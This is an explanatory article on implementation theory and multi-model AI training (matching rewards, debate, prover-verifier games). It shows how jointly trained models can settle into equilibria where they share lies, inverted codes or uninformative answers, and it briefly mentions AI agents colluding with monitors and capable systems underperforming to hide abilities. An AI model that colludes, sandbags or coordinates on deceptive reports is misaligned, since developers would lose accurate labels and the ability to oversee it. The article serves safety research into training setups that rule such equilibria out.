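# Training setups where the intended behavior is only one of several equilibria

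## What it means for a training setup to have several equilibria

Most machine learning systems are trained alone. A training program scores one model's outputs and adjusts the model so that it scores higher. Some proposals for making AI systems truthful instead train several models together, and each model's score depends on what the others do. Two models might argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, or one might write proofs for another to check. Researchers who propose such setups often defend them by showing that when every model behaves as intended, no model could score higher by changing only its own behavior. Game theorists call this situation an equilibrium.

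A game can have many equilibria, and the argument for the intended behavior covers only one of them. In the others, the models may lie, send meaningless messages or cheat together, yet no model could do better by changing only its own behavior. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s in implementation theory, the study of when a designer can write rules that leave no bad equilibrium.

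### Training as a game

A mathematical game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for each that depends on everyone's choices. In a training game, the players are the models. A model's strategy, which machine learning researchers call its policy, is the rule that maps its inputs to outputs, and the model's numerical parameters determine that rule. The payoff is the reward that the training program assigns. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), a study of how a weak but trusted network can learn to check a stronger one, uses this form. Each network has a set of possible parameters and a loss (a reward with the sign reversed) that depends on the parameters of all the networks.

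A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Write s₁ and s₂ for the strategies of two players and u₁ for the first player's payoff. The condition for the first player is

u₁(s₁, s₂) ≥ u₁(t, s₂) for every strategy t open to it,

and the second player must satisfy the same condition with the roles exchanged. An approximate equilibrium is looser, since a player may still gain up to a small stated amount ε by changing.

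Training resembles a search for a Nash equilibrium. At each step, the program slightly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that raises that model's own reward, given how the other models currently behave. At a Nash equilibrium, no such direction exists for any model, so the updates can't improve any model's reward. Training can also stall elsewhere, because small updates find only nearby improvements and can miss a large change that would raise a model's reward. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore also define a local Nash equilibrium, which compares each strategy only with a limited set of alternatives.

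Training may also never settle. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2025) starts from an older result that players who follow the simple rule of shifting toward actions that would have worked better in the past approach a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, players' choices can be linked as if each player had received advice from a shared signal, and no player gains by ignoring that advice. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so a designer who expects this kind of learning has to consider at least as many possible end points as there are Nash equilibria.

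The order of moves matters too. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy first, anticipating the follower's optimal response. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the same pair of networks using Nash equilibrium when they choose simultaneously and Stackelberg equilibrium when one moves first.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss; any other game is general-sum. This difference affects how much harm multiple equilibria can do. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player gets the same payoff in every Nash equilibrium, though the players' behavior may differ. In a general-sum game, the players may all do well in one equilibrium and badly in another, and they may do well in a way that harms the designer.

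In economics, a mechanism is the set of rules that turns the players' messages or actions into outcomes and rewards. A social choice rule is the designer's goal, written as a map from each state of the world to the outcomes wanted in that state. Maskin (2007) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, that the designer generally does not know which state has occurred and so needs a mechanism to get that information from people who have their own aims.

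With AI models, it is also uncertain what those aims are. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, note that a model's preferences can be equated with its rewards, but that the preferences that emerge from present-day training are often opaque. An analysis of the training game equates the two, so it covers what the reward procedure favors. A model could still come out of training with some other disposition.

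### Two models rewarded for matching

Suppose a developer wants to know whether answers to hard questions are right but can't check them, while two models can. For each answer, both models observe the true state, which is A if the answer is right and B if it is wrong. Each then reports "A" or "B" without seeing the other's report, and gets a reward of 1 if the reports match and 0 otherwise. The developer hopes the models will match by reporting the true state, since it is the one thing they have in common.

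A model that does not randomize has four strategies: report the truth, invert it, always say A, or always say B. If 70 percent of the answers are right, a model's average reward is as follows.

| One model's strategy | Other reports truth | Other inverts | Other always says A | Other always says B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Invert | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Always A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
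| Always B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

The best reply to any strategy is the same strategy. All four shared strategies are therefore Nash equilibria, all four pay 1, and a model that departs from any of them alone loses at least 0.3. For the developer they are very different. Shared truth labels every answer correctly and shared inversion labels every answer wrongly, while "always A" is correct 70 percent of the time and "always B" 30 percent, without either telling the developer anything about a particular answer. Economists would call the last two uninformative equilibria, because the reports do not depend on what the models know. Inversion does carry the information, but in a code to which the developer has no key. (If the models can randomize there are five more equilibria, in which both toss a fair coin in one state or in both. These pay less.)

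The reward never favors a report for being true. Suppose that in state A the two models say "A" with probabilities x and y. They match with probability xy + (1 − x)(1 − y), which has slope 2y − 1 in x. So training pushes each model toward whichever report the other gives more than half the time. If both models start out saying "A" in 60 percent of cases regardless of the state, training drives them to always say "A". They learn to report the truth only if they start out leaning at least slightly toward it in both states.

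Letting one model commit first does not help, because the follower copies whatever the leader does. The leader earns 1 in every case, so all four outcomes are also Stackelberg equilibria. Allowing approximate equilibria makes the problem slightly worse. Suppose 2 percent of answers are wrong, and one model reports truthfully while the other always says A. They match 98 percent of the time, and neither could gain more than 0.02 by switching. With a tolerance of 0.02, this pair counts as an equilibrium, even though one model ignores the evidence and misses the rare errors the developer wanted to find.

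### Partial and full implementation

The developer's social choice rule in this example is to label the answer "right" in state A and "wrong" in state B. The matching reward partially implements this rule, which means that at least one equilibrium of the mechanism gives the wanted outcome. It does not achieve full implementation, which requires that an equilibrium exists and that every equilibrium gives a wanted outcome. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux distinguish full from partial implementation in the same way.

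The definition concerns outcomes, not the literal wording of reports. If a developer decided beforehand to take every report to mean its opposite, the inverting equilibrium would give the intended outcome, but the truthful one no longer would.

"Honesty is an equilibrium" and "every equilibrium is honest" are thus separate claims, and a proof of the first is no evidence for the second. The first claim means that a model gets the most reward by being honest if the other model is honest. It doesn't cover what gets the most reward if the other model is not honest. *Implementation Theory* (Palfrey, 1995) splits the task into incentive compatibility, meaning that some equilibrium produces the wanted outcome, and uniqueness, meaning that no equilibrium produces anything else.

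He also shows how little the first half can guarantee. Suppose a designer asks three or more players, who all know the state, to report it in full. If all of them agree, or all but one, the designer carries out what the goal prescribes for the reported state; otherwise a fixed fallback applies. Honesty is an equilibrium whatever the goal, since a single dissenter cannot change the result. But the same reasoning makes every unanimous report an equilibrium in every state, including false reports. *Implementation Theory*, a survey by Maskin and Sjöström (2002), treats this as a general difficulty with designs that ask people to reveal what they know.

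Full implementation is sometimes possible. In an example of Maskin's an energy authority wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Only two consumers, Alice and Bob, know the state, and their preferences depend on it:

| | State 1, best to worst | State 2, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
| Bob | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

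The authority can't learn the state by asking Alice and Bob, because Alice prefers gas to oil in both states and Bob prefers oil to gas in both. Instead, it has Alice choose Top or Bottom while Bob chooses Left or Right. Top-Left gives oil, Top-Right coal, Bottom-Left nuclear power and Bottom-Right gas. In state 1, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does, and Alice's best reply is Top, which gives oil. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does, and Bob's best reply is Right, which gives gas. Each state therefore has exactly one Nash equilibrium, which gives the outcome the authority wants in that state.

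The rules can separate the states because Alice and Bob rank the options differently in each. The two reporters, however, earn the same rewards for the same reports whether the answer is right or wrong, so any pair of reports that is stable in one state is stable in the other. Maskin's 1977 theorem generalizes this observation into a condition that a goal must meet for rules to fully implement it.

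The exact tie among the four equilibria is specific to the matching game. In other models, the honest equilibrium may give participants a higher or lower payoff than the others. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which scores language models by how well their answers help to predict the answers of others, proves that honest answering is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher payoff. This improves on the plain matching reward but falls short of full implementation, because training may not end in the equilibrium with the highest payoff. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) analyzes a case in which a principal asks workers whether they are experts. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium, but so is every worker claiming to be an expert, and the workers are better off in the second. The principal cannot fix this by changing the rules. By a result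 from 1985, any mechanism that achieves the principal's goal in an equilibrium robust to what the workers know about one another has a second such equilibrium, which produces the same outcome as when all the workers claim to be experts.

Having several equilibria also makes experiments harder to interpret. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tests language models in a standard economic model of advice, where an informed sender writes to a receiver whose interests differ somewhat from its own. "Babbling", in which the message is unrelated to what the sender knows, is always an equilibrium. More informative equilibria also exist, up to a limit that depends on the conflict of interest. The benchmark compares language models with the most informative equilibrium. A language model that reveals less may be failing to communicate, or it may be correctly playing a less informative equilibrium.

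### Setups that face the same question

In any setup that rewards models according to what other models do, it is an open question whether good behavior holds in every equilibrium or only in some. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. In prover-verifier training, one model tries to convince another, which is rewarded for deciding correctly. Anil and colleagues describe the two as collaborators when the true answer is "yes" and adversaries when it is "no", so the game is general-sum. Some methods give models reward for agreeing with one another, as in the matching example but usually with more elaborate scores. Others train a model against a reward model, a second network trained to approximate human judgment. In self-play, a model trains against copies of itself, for instance with one attacking and the other defending.

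*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, aims to find mechanisms "to direct strategic AI agents to desirable equilibria". Its research questions include how varied and stable the equilibria are when an AI system chooses what information to reveal, under what assumptions debate fails, and how to prevent collusion between AI agents and the systems that monitor them. The institute posted the agenda in August 2025 as part of the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million.

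Bergemann and colleagues give a general framework for determining which behavior a designer can obtain in at least one equilibrium. They show by example that penalizing two agents for disagreeing may not push them toward the right action, since the agents "might simply choose the same fixed action". For that example, they build a different reward with a single equilibrium, which is close to the one the designer wants. They call robust full implementation important but leave it to future work.

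## When rules can exclude every bad equilibrium

In the energy example, the authority wants a fuel that both Alice and Bob rank first or second, which is oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. A two-by-two game leads them to that fuel in each state. The game works because their rankings change between the states. Maskin attributes the changes to how much consumers care about the future, which is little in state 1 and a great deal in state 2. Alice wants convenience and expects nuclear power to become much easier to use, so it moves from last in her ranking in state 1 to first in state 2. Bob wants safety, and nuclear waste is a long-run problem, so nuclear power moves from first to last in his.

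Simply asking Alice and Bob for the state fails because each ranks oil and gas the same way in every state. If the authority flips a coin between the two fuels whenever their answers differ, Alice always says "state 2" and Bob always says "state 1", so the coin flip always determines the fuel.

The two-by-two game also includes coal and nuclear power as outcomes. Top-Left, the equilibrium in state 1, is not an equilibrium in state 2 because Alice prefers nuclear power to oil there and would switch to Bottom to get it. Bottom-Right, the equilibrium in state 2, is not an equilibrium in state 1 because Bob would switch to Left to get nuclear power. The authority never wants nuclear power, but including it prevents each state's equilibrium from also being an equilibrium in the other state.

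### Maskin monotonicity

Maskin's general condition concerns exactly such changes in ranking. Write F(θ) for the set of outcomes the designer wants in state θ, and Lᵢ(a, θ) for the set of outcomes that player i likes no better than a in that state. The rule F is Maskin monotonic if the following holds for every outcome a and every pair of states θ and θ′:

if a ∈ F(θ), and Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every player i, then a ∈ F(θ′).

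If the designer wants a in one state, and a doesn't fall below any alternative in anyone's ranking when the state changes, the designer must still want a. If a does fall below some alternative in someone's ranking, the condition imposes nothing. The energy authority's rule satisfies the condition. From state 1 to state 2, oil falls below coal and nuclear power in Alice's ranking, so the authority may stop wanting oil. From state 2 to state 1, gas falls below the same two fuels in Bob's ranking, so the authority may stop wanting gas.

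Maskin then changes the example so that the condition fails:

| | State 1, best to worst | State 2, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | gas, oil, nuclear, coal |
| Bob | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | nuclear, oil, coal, gas |
| The authority wants | oil | nuclear |

The states differ only in the bottom of Alice's ranking. Both consumers still rank oil second, and neither moves any option from below oil to above it, but the authority no longer wants oil.

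No mechanism can fully implement this rule. If one did, it would have a Nash equilibrium in state 1 that gives oil, with Alice playing s₁ and Bob playing s₂. The same strategies would also be an equilibrium in state 2. Bob's ranking is the same in both states, so if he can't gain by switching in state 1, he can't gain in state 2. Alice could gain in state 2 only by a switch that gives gas, the one fuel she prefers to oil there. But she also prefers gas to oil in state 1, so she would have gained from the same switch in that state, and s₁ and s₂ would not have been an equilibrium. The mechanism would therefore have an equilibrium that gives oil in state 2, where the authority wants nuclear power.

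Maskin and Sjöström give the general proof in two lines. At an equilibrium that gives a in state θ, every outcome player i could reach by changing only its own message lies in Lᵢ(a, θ). If Lᵢ(a, θ) is contained in Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every player, no player can gain by changing its message in θ′ either, so the messages that form the good equilibrium in θ also form the bad one in θ′. The proof doesn't depend on the number of messages or how the rules use them, so a cleverer mechanism would not help.

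Monotonicity can be a very restrictive condition. Suppose voters may hold any strict ranking of the candidates, the rule always picks a single winner, and at least three candidates can win. Maskin and Sjöström report that the only monotonic rule is then a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favorite always wins.

Conversely, with at least three players, every monotonic rule that satisfies "no veto power" has a mechanism that fully implements it. No veto power means that if all players but one rank the same outcome first, the designer counts that outcome as wanted. The proof constructs a mechanism in which each player names a state, an outcome and a number. If everyone names the same state and the same wanted outcome, the designer carries out that outcome. If one player dissents, the designer grants the dissenter's request only if, in the state the others named, the dissenter would like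 it no better than the agreed outcome.

A player can't gain by dissenting from the truth under this rule. If the players agree on a false state that leads to an unwanted outcome, monotonicity guarantees that one of them can gain by requesting a different outcome, one that is an improvement in the true state but would not be in the reported state. The rule uses the numbers to settle all remaining disagreements, in a way similar to what economists call an integer game.

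Maskin explains that the designer's task is easier with three players than with two. When two players disagree, the designer can't tell which of them departed from the equilibrium, but a third player's agreement with one of them shows that it was the other. He also notes that the no-veto-power condition always holds when players compete for shares of a divisible good, since no two of them can rank the same division first. In training, the designer needs to check the condition, because a program with capped rewards can give every model the top score at once.

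### When the models want only reward

Both theorems depend on players whose rankings change with the state, and models trained for reward may have no such rankings. The argument that follows is an inference from the economists' theorems to trained models, and the economists do not state it themselves.

Let the state θ be whatever the developer wants to know. Each model i sends a message mᵢ, chosen from a set that is the same in every state, and receives a reward rᵢ(m₁, …, mₙ). The reward formula doesn't include θ because the developer can't observe it. If each model wants only reward, the players, available messages and payoffs are the same in every state, so the game has the same equilibria in every state.

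Suppose the developer responds to the messages in some equilibrium of this game with the label "right". That equilibrium produces the label "right" whether the answer is right or wrong. Full implementation requires every equilibrium to produce the wanted label in each state, so the wanted label must be the same in every state. Only constant goals, such as calling every answer right, meet this requirement. Maskin monotonicity leads to the same conclusion. If no ranking changes between states, no outcome falls in any ranking, so the designer must want the same outcomes in every state.

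The underlying result about identical games is well established. *Implementation with partial provability* (Ben-Porath and Lipman, 2012) proves it for players whose preferences do not vary and who have no evidence to present, and notes that it holds for any class of mechanisms and any equilibrium concept. A developer therefore can't avoid this result by adding rounds of discussion, having one model commit first or counting only the more plausible equilibria.

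Accepting a small chance of error doesn't help either. In virtual implementation, the designer fully implements a rule that differs from the wanted one with arbitrarily small probability. This makes many more goals attainable, but not when preferences over outcomes are the same in every state, as Kartik and Tercieux (2012) observe in *Implementation with evidence*. If an equilibrium leads to the label "right" with probability q in every state, it errs with probability 1 − q on right answers and q on wrong ones, so at least one of these error rates is a half or more.

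In each state, the two reporters' game has two equilibria without randomizing: both say A or both say B. A policy selects one for each of the two states, which gives the 2 × 2 = 4 shared strategies. If we also count the equilibrium in which both toss a coin, each state has three and there are 3 × 3 = 9 in total. The additional five earn less reward. The total grows quickly with the number of cases the models can tell apart. With ten distinct questions that each have two possible answers, the models could agree on any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 answer sheets, which all earn the same reward even though only one is entirely correct.

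Partial implementation is still possible, because the models can use the true state to coordinate. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2021) calls it trivial in this setting, since the designer only has to punish players heavily for disagreeing about the state.

A developer who wants more has to change one of the assumptions. If models cared about the outcome itself and ranked outcomes differently in different states, the developer would be in the energy authority's position. But the authority knew both possible pairs of rankings when it designed its game, and developers rarely know that much about a model's preferences. Economists have studied three other changes: letting players present evidence, giving them a slight aversion to lying, and giving them private information about one another.

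### Evidence that a judge can check

In this literature, evidence is anything a player can present in some states but not in others. Ben-Porath and Lipman give the example of a person who may or may not be able to play the piano. A pianist can prove it by playing a piece. Someone who can't play can only make random noises, which prove nothing because a pianist could make them too. Much evidence about AI outputs is one-sided in the same way. A model can prove that a program has a bug by giving an input that makes the program fail, but it often has no comparably short proof that a program is free of bugs. Bergemann and colleagues build the same asymmetry into their model of AI capabilities, where a capable system can hide an ability by underperforming but a less capable one can't fake it.

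Ben-Porath and Lipman call their condition measurability. It requires that whenever the designer wants different outcomes in two states, at least one player has different evidence available in those states. If preferences do not vary between states, a rule must meet this condition to be fully implemented. If the designer can also impose fines and pay rewards, and there is a limit to how much players care about the outcome, the condition is sufficient, even with only two players.

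Their two-player mechanism applies to the reporters. Suppose model 1 can prove that an answer is wrong (state B) whenever it is, but can never prove that an answer is right (state A), and model 2 has no evidence. Model 1 claims A or B, and model 2 accepts or challenges the claim. The label is always model 1's original claim. If model 2 accepts, nobody pays. If model 2 challenges, model 1 may present its proof, and the following payments apply, with model 1's listed first.

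| | Model 1 claimed A (right) | Model 1 claimed B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 proves B | −F, +F | −F, −F |
| Model 1 presents no proof | −F − ε, −F | −F − ε, +F |

The fine F is larger than anything a model could gain from a different label, and ε is small. The argument works backward from the last step. After a challenge, model 1 presents its proof if it has one, because it would otherwise lose ε, so a proof appears exactly when the answer is wrong. Model 2 therefore gains F by challenging a false claim and loses F by challenging a true one, so it challenges only false claims. Model 1 then does best by making a true claim, and neither model pays a fine in equilibrium.

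This argument uses subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each player to act optimally at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. Ordinary Nash equilibrium lacks this requirement, so it allows a bad outcome. Suppose the answer is wrong, model 1 claims that it is right, and model 1 would withhold its proof if challenged. Model 2 would then lose F by challenging, so it accepts. Neither model can gain by changing only its own strategy, because model 1 loses nothing by planning to withhold its proof as long as model 2 never challenges. Training could get stuck here, since model 1 would learn to present its proof only if model 2 challenged often enough for the lost ε to affect the updates.

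Other mechanisms also exclude the bad Nash equilibria. Ben-Porath and Lipman's mechanism works for three or more players who move at the same time, with transfers as small as the designer likes, but it relies on an integer game. Banerjee and colleagues' mechanism works for two players in a single simultaneous round, without an integer game, and it covers randomized strategies. In their mechanism, each player reports a state and presents one item of evidence. The payments remove lies one at a time, according to who could refute them.

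In their example, a government asks a construction firm and an environmental group how much a project threatens nature. The true threat is medium. The firm has evidence that the threat isn't low, but nobody can refute the claim that it is high. If it were high, though, both parties could prove it, so the lack of that proof distinguishes a medium threat from a high one. If one party holds even a single piece of evidence in one state that it lacks in another, the government can choose different outcomes in the two states.

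For trained models, the most basic requirement is that some model can find evidence wherever the wanted label changes, and that the judge can check it. Debate is meant to meet this requirement by having a human judge the last step of an argument. Models may also search for a flaw and fail to find it, so neither the developer nor the other models know what evidence is available. *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (2022) studies this case. At each state, players receive evidence at random, and the designer relies on differences in how likely each item is. One player's report of the state then serves as a forecast of the other's evidence, and a scoring rule can reward that forecast for accuracy.

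Forgery must also lower the forger's payoff. Ben-Porath and Lipman's results still hold if players can forge evidence, as long as doing so lowers their payoff by some positive amount δ and the designer sets ε below δ. When model 1 saves only ε by presenting a proof, it won't give up δ to fake one. If a model wants only reward, forgery has to reduce its reward, for example because the judge catches and penalizes some forgeries. If models can make persuasive fakes without losing any payoff, any model can present the "proof" in any state, and the models are back to playing the same game in every state.

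Kartik and Tercieux add that the designer must be able to reward a player for disproving a false claim. They give an example in which a player could refute the others' lie but has no reason to, because the lie already gets it its favorite outcome. The matching game has this problem because both reporters earn the top score of 1 when they share a lie. To give either of them a reason to refute it, the developer would have to score a valid refutation above 1, which is impossible on a reward scale that stops at 1.

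### A small cost of lying

The argument about identical games also assumes that lying does not in itself make a player worse off. Kartik and Tercieux suppose instead that a player loses a small amount ε by reporting a false state. They extend Maskin's condition from outcomes to pairs of an outcome and a report. When the state changes from θ to θ′, the report "θ" becomes false, so any pair that includes it falls in that player's ranking. The extended condition therefore holds whatever the designer's goal. If there are three or more players and nearly all of them never agree on the best outcome, every rule is fully implementable as long as at least one player in each state has this aversion to lying, however weak.

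A slightly honest model would not fix the matching game, however. If both reporters share a lie, a model that switches to the truth gains ε and loses its matching reward of 1. The lie remains an equilibrium unless ε is larger than 1. The rewards have to be set up so that the honest player loses nothing by telling the truth.

*Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* (Holden, Kartik and Tercieux, 2012) does this with two players. Player 1's report alone decides the outcome. Player 2's report only checks it, and player 1 pays a fine if the two disagree. For the reporters, the developer could reward model 1 for matching as before and give model 2 a reward c whatever happens. If the true state is A and model 2 has a slight aversion to lying, the payoffs are as follows, with model 1's first.

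| | Model 2 says A | Model 2 says B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 says A | 1, c + ε | 0, c |
| Model 1 says B | 0, c + ε | 1, c |

In state A, model 2 does better by saying A whatever model 1 does, so model 1 does better by saying A too. The same argument applies in state B with the letters swapped, so truth-telling is the only equilibrium in either state. This holds for any ε above zero. Model 1 only needs to predict that model 2 will not choose a report that is worse for model 2 in every case.

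More elaborate versions can do worse. Holden and colleagues describe a mechanism in which three players, all slightly averse to lying, each report one of three states. The majority report decides the outcome, and everyone pays a large fine if all three reports differ. If the players don't randomize, the only equilibrium is for all of them to tell the truth. But if the true state is 1 and the players are indifferent between the outcomes for states 2 and 3, there is another equilibrium in which one player reports state 2 and the other two choose at random between states 2 and 3. Someone who ignored randomized strategies would therefore wrongly conclude that the mechanism is safe.

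This approach requires some honesty to exist before the game begins. A flat reward would not make model 2 more or less honest, and it would not stop other influences from eroding its honesty. Model 2 must also know the true state and use words as the developer does. Holden and colleagues define honesty as a preference for the message that the player believes is truthful, so a model that sincerely used "A" to mean "wrong" would meet their definition but still mislead the developer.

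Model 2 must also be indifferent to model 1's reward. Suppose it values each unit of that reward at w, perhaps because the two are copies of one model that share a score. If both say B in state A, model 2 gets c + w, while switching to the truth would give it c + ε, so the shared lie is an equilibrium again whenever w is at least ε. Since ε, the aversion to lying, may be tiny, even a tiny w can make the mechanism fail.

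A developer with such a model doesn't need model 1 if model 2 has no preference about the label. The developer can give model 2 the flat reward and use its answer directly. The mechanism is more useful when model 2 does have a preference and would lie to change the label. Under the mechanism, model 2's report doesn't affect the label, so it has no reason to lie. Model 1 may also prefer a different label, but the fine outweighs that preference. The developer can also use the setup to train model 1 to be truthful, with model 2 as the reference, but only on questions that model 2 can answer.

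### Private signals about other players

So far every player has known the true state. In practice, two models may each see only part of the relevant information or make different mistakes. Each model's information then affects its predictions about what the other has seen, and a designer may be able to use those predictions.

*Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* (Yan, 2024) gives an example close to the matching game. A company's board consults a senior and a junior analyst, who each privately see a signal that demand is high or low. The signals tend to agree. The board wants to leave the market if the senior analyst's signal is low, invest if both signals are high, and otherwise carry on as before. It pays the analysts only if their reports agree. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so are always saying "high", always saying "low", and always reporting the opposite of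 the signal.

Yan adds a compliance officer and a chief executive, who see no signals about demand but have preferences over what the company does. The board lets them propose a different way of turning reports into decisions, but adopts a proposal only if the proposer could not benefit from it when the analysts are honest. Under the right preferences, the compliance officer can break the equilibria in which the analysts always say the same thing, but nobody can break the inverted equilibrium.

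That changes if the chief executive receives a noisy signal about what the analysts saw. She likes investing best and leaving the market least. If her signal makes it more likely that both analysts saw high demand than that both saw low demand, she can propose that two "low" reports lead to investment and two "high" reports to exit. This swap makes her worse off if the analysts are honest and better off if they are inverting their reports. She therefore proposes it only if they are inverting, which eliminates the inverted equilibrium. When her signal instead points to a disagreement in which the senior analyst saw high demand, she can eliminate that equilibrium by proposing a similar swap of the decisions for mixed reports.

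The general condition, Bayesian monotonicity, applies this test to every possible deception, meaning every plan by which players with one kind of information pose as players with another. For each deception that changes the outcome, some player must have an alternative plan. The player must never prefer this plan when the others are honest, but must prefer it when they carry out the deception, given at least one thing the player might know. Yan also proves that extra information about other players never helps with partial implementation, because honesty must then be optimal for each signal a player might receive, rather than only on average. The only benefit of the extra information is that it helps remove bad equilibria.

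For models that want only reward, however, this approach cannot exclude every uninformative equilibrium, because one always exists, whatever the models know about one another. This follows from the earlier argument. Suppose every model ignores its private signal. The models are then playing the plain message game with rewards r₁ to rₙ. Every game with finitely many players and messages has a Nash equilibrium, though it may involve randomizing. If the others play their part of that equilibrium regardless of their signals, a model gains nothing by using its own signal and can do no better than play its part too.

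Yan's company faces the same limit, since its analysts care only about money and the two executives' rankings of the options are fixed. A mechanism that removes every bad equilibrium in this setting must offer an unlimited set of messages, as an integer game does, so that the players have no stable way to ignore their signals. Language models produce outputs of bounded length from a fixed vocabulary, so they can send only a finite number of different messages. Private signals could still help a developer remove other bad equilibria, such as a shared inverted code, but a third model would need a stake in the label and information about what the reporters had seen.

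The developer would also have to know a lot about the models' beliefs. Bergemann and colleagues show that if models with different private information always hold different beliefs about their fellow players, and if rewards are unlimited, the developer can use scoring rules on those beliefs to make any feasible behavior an equilibrium. The result covers only partial implementation, and it assumes the developer knows what each type of model believes about the others.

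## Constructions that remove unwanted equilibria

Maskin proved his positive theorem with a single mechanism that works for every goal the theorem covers. Unlike the energy authority, a designer who uses it does not have to search for a special game. However, the mechanism includes an integer game, in which players compete to name the highest number. Critics consider this device unnatural, and economists have developed several alternatives.

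### Maskin's mechanism and the integer game

Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, sets out a standard version with three rules, the first two of which are described above. Rule 1 carries out a wanted outcome if everyone agrees on it. Rule 2 grants a lone dissenter's request only if, in the state the others named, the dissenter would like it no better than the agreed outcome. To agree, players must also name the number 0. In every other case, rule 3 gives the player who named the highest number the outcome that player asked for. Ties go to whichever tied player comes first in a fixed order.

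Rule 3 is the integer game. Suppose three players want different outcomes and name the numbers 5, 9 and 12. The third player wins with the highest number, but the first would do better by naming 13, and then the second would do better by naming 14. The same thing happens under rule 2, because any player other than the dissenter can start such a contest by naming a high number. Disagreement can therefore be stable only if all players but one already have their favorite outcome. Under the no-veto-power condition, the designer wants that outcome too.

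Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, called constructions like the integer game "tail-chasing". The integer game removes a bad equilibrium without giving the players anything better to settle on. A player can always name a higher number than the others, so players who want different outcomes are never all content. The theory predicts that players will end up in an equilibrium, so it rules out disagreement, which contains no equilibrium. It doesn't explain what players would do if they started out disagreeing.

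Jackson's paper assumes only that players avoid dominated strategies, meaning strategies for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Under this assumption, a designer who may use any mechanism can implement any goal, given a basic condition on preferences. Jackson used an example to show that this result depends on questionable features such as the integer game. He therefore proposed bounded mechanisms, in which every dominated strategy is dominated by an undominated one. This rules out endless chains of ever better replies.

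Limiting the numbers doesn't solve the problem. Maskin and Sjöström use a "modulo game", in which each of n players names a number from 1 to n. The designer divides the sum by n, and the remainder determines whose request wins. Any player who knows the others' numbers can choose a number that makes its own request win, so again the players never settle on fixed numbers. But they can also randomize. Suppose four players want four different outcomes, and each asks for its favorite and draws its number at random. Each then wins a quarter of the time, and none can improve its chances by changing its number, so this is an equilibrium. It produces a lottery over the four favorites, whatever the designer wanted.

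Randomizing can also produce bad equilibria in the original mechanism. A player who can't predict the others' messages may not risk asking for its favorite outcome. The request would succeed if the others disagree, but if they agree, rule 2 might give the player something much worse than it would have had by not asking. Maskin and Sjöström describe a repair in which each player submits a plan listing what it would request for every possible agreement among the others, which lets it compete in the integer game without that risk. This version excludes bad randomized equilibria as well, but the integers still have no upper limit.

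To use Maskin's mechanism in training, a developer would need at least three models whose preferences over outcomes vary with the state and that can name numbers of any size. Language models can't do this because their outputs are bounded. Suppose the largest number they can write is 999. If all the models name 999 and ask for different outcomes, the first model in the fixed order gets its favorite. No other model can outbid it, and it has no reason to change. Training would push the numbers upward until it reached this equilibrium, or one like it, and the result would depend on the tie-breaking rule.

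Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava (1994) found a bounded mechanism for dividing goods among players that doesn't use an integer or modulo game. In the two-player version that Maskin and Sjöström present, each player reports both players' preferences. A player gets its share only if its report about the other player matches that player's report about itself. This gives each player a reason to match the other's self-description, but no reason to describe itself truthfully.

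The mechanism supplies that reason by allowing another kind of message, in which a player offers the other player a choice between two bundles of goods and gets nothing itself. The designer chooses for the recipient, based on the preferences the recipient reported. A recipient that lied about its preferences may therefore get the bundle it likes less.

Maskin and Sjöström find this disturbing, because players have a reason to describe themselves truthfully only if the other player might make an offer that is certain to earn the player making it nothing. This would be a serious problem in training, because the models would soon learn not to make such offers and would then have no incentive to describe themselves truthfully. The developer would have to make the offers itself, at random, for as long as training continued.

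### Splitting the outcome into small pieces

Matsushima (1988) and Abreu and Sen (1991) independently found that virtual implementation, which allows a small chance of the wrong outcome, makes Maskin monotonicity much easier to satisfy.

The altered energy example, where full implementation was impossible, shows why. Its two states differ only in that Alice ranks coal above nuclear power in state 1 and below it in state 2. The authority can replace the oil it wants in state 1 with a lottery that gives oil with 97 percent probability and each of the other three fuels with 1 percent. A second lottery moves the 1 percent for coal to nuclear power. Alice prefers the first lottery in state 1 and the second in state 2. The first lottery therefore falls in her ranking, so the authority may stop wanting it in state 2.

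If every outcome has some probability, a mechanism can detect any change in preferences, even one between two outcomes that the designer never wants. Serrano proves that with three or more players, none of whom is indifferent among all the outcomes, every goal that depends only on the players' preferences is virtually implementable. His short proof applies Maskin's mechanism to the slightly altered goal, so it still relies on the integer game.

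Abreu and Matsushima (1992) removed the integer game in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*. Their mechanism needs three or more players, has finitely many messages and works even if the players randomize. It relies on repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated strategies, which give a player a lower payoff than some alternative whatever the other players do. A sensible player will not use such a strategy. Once the players rule these strategies out for one another, others may become strictly dominated, and the process can continue until each player has only one strategy left.

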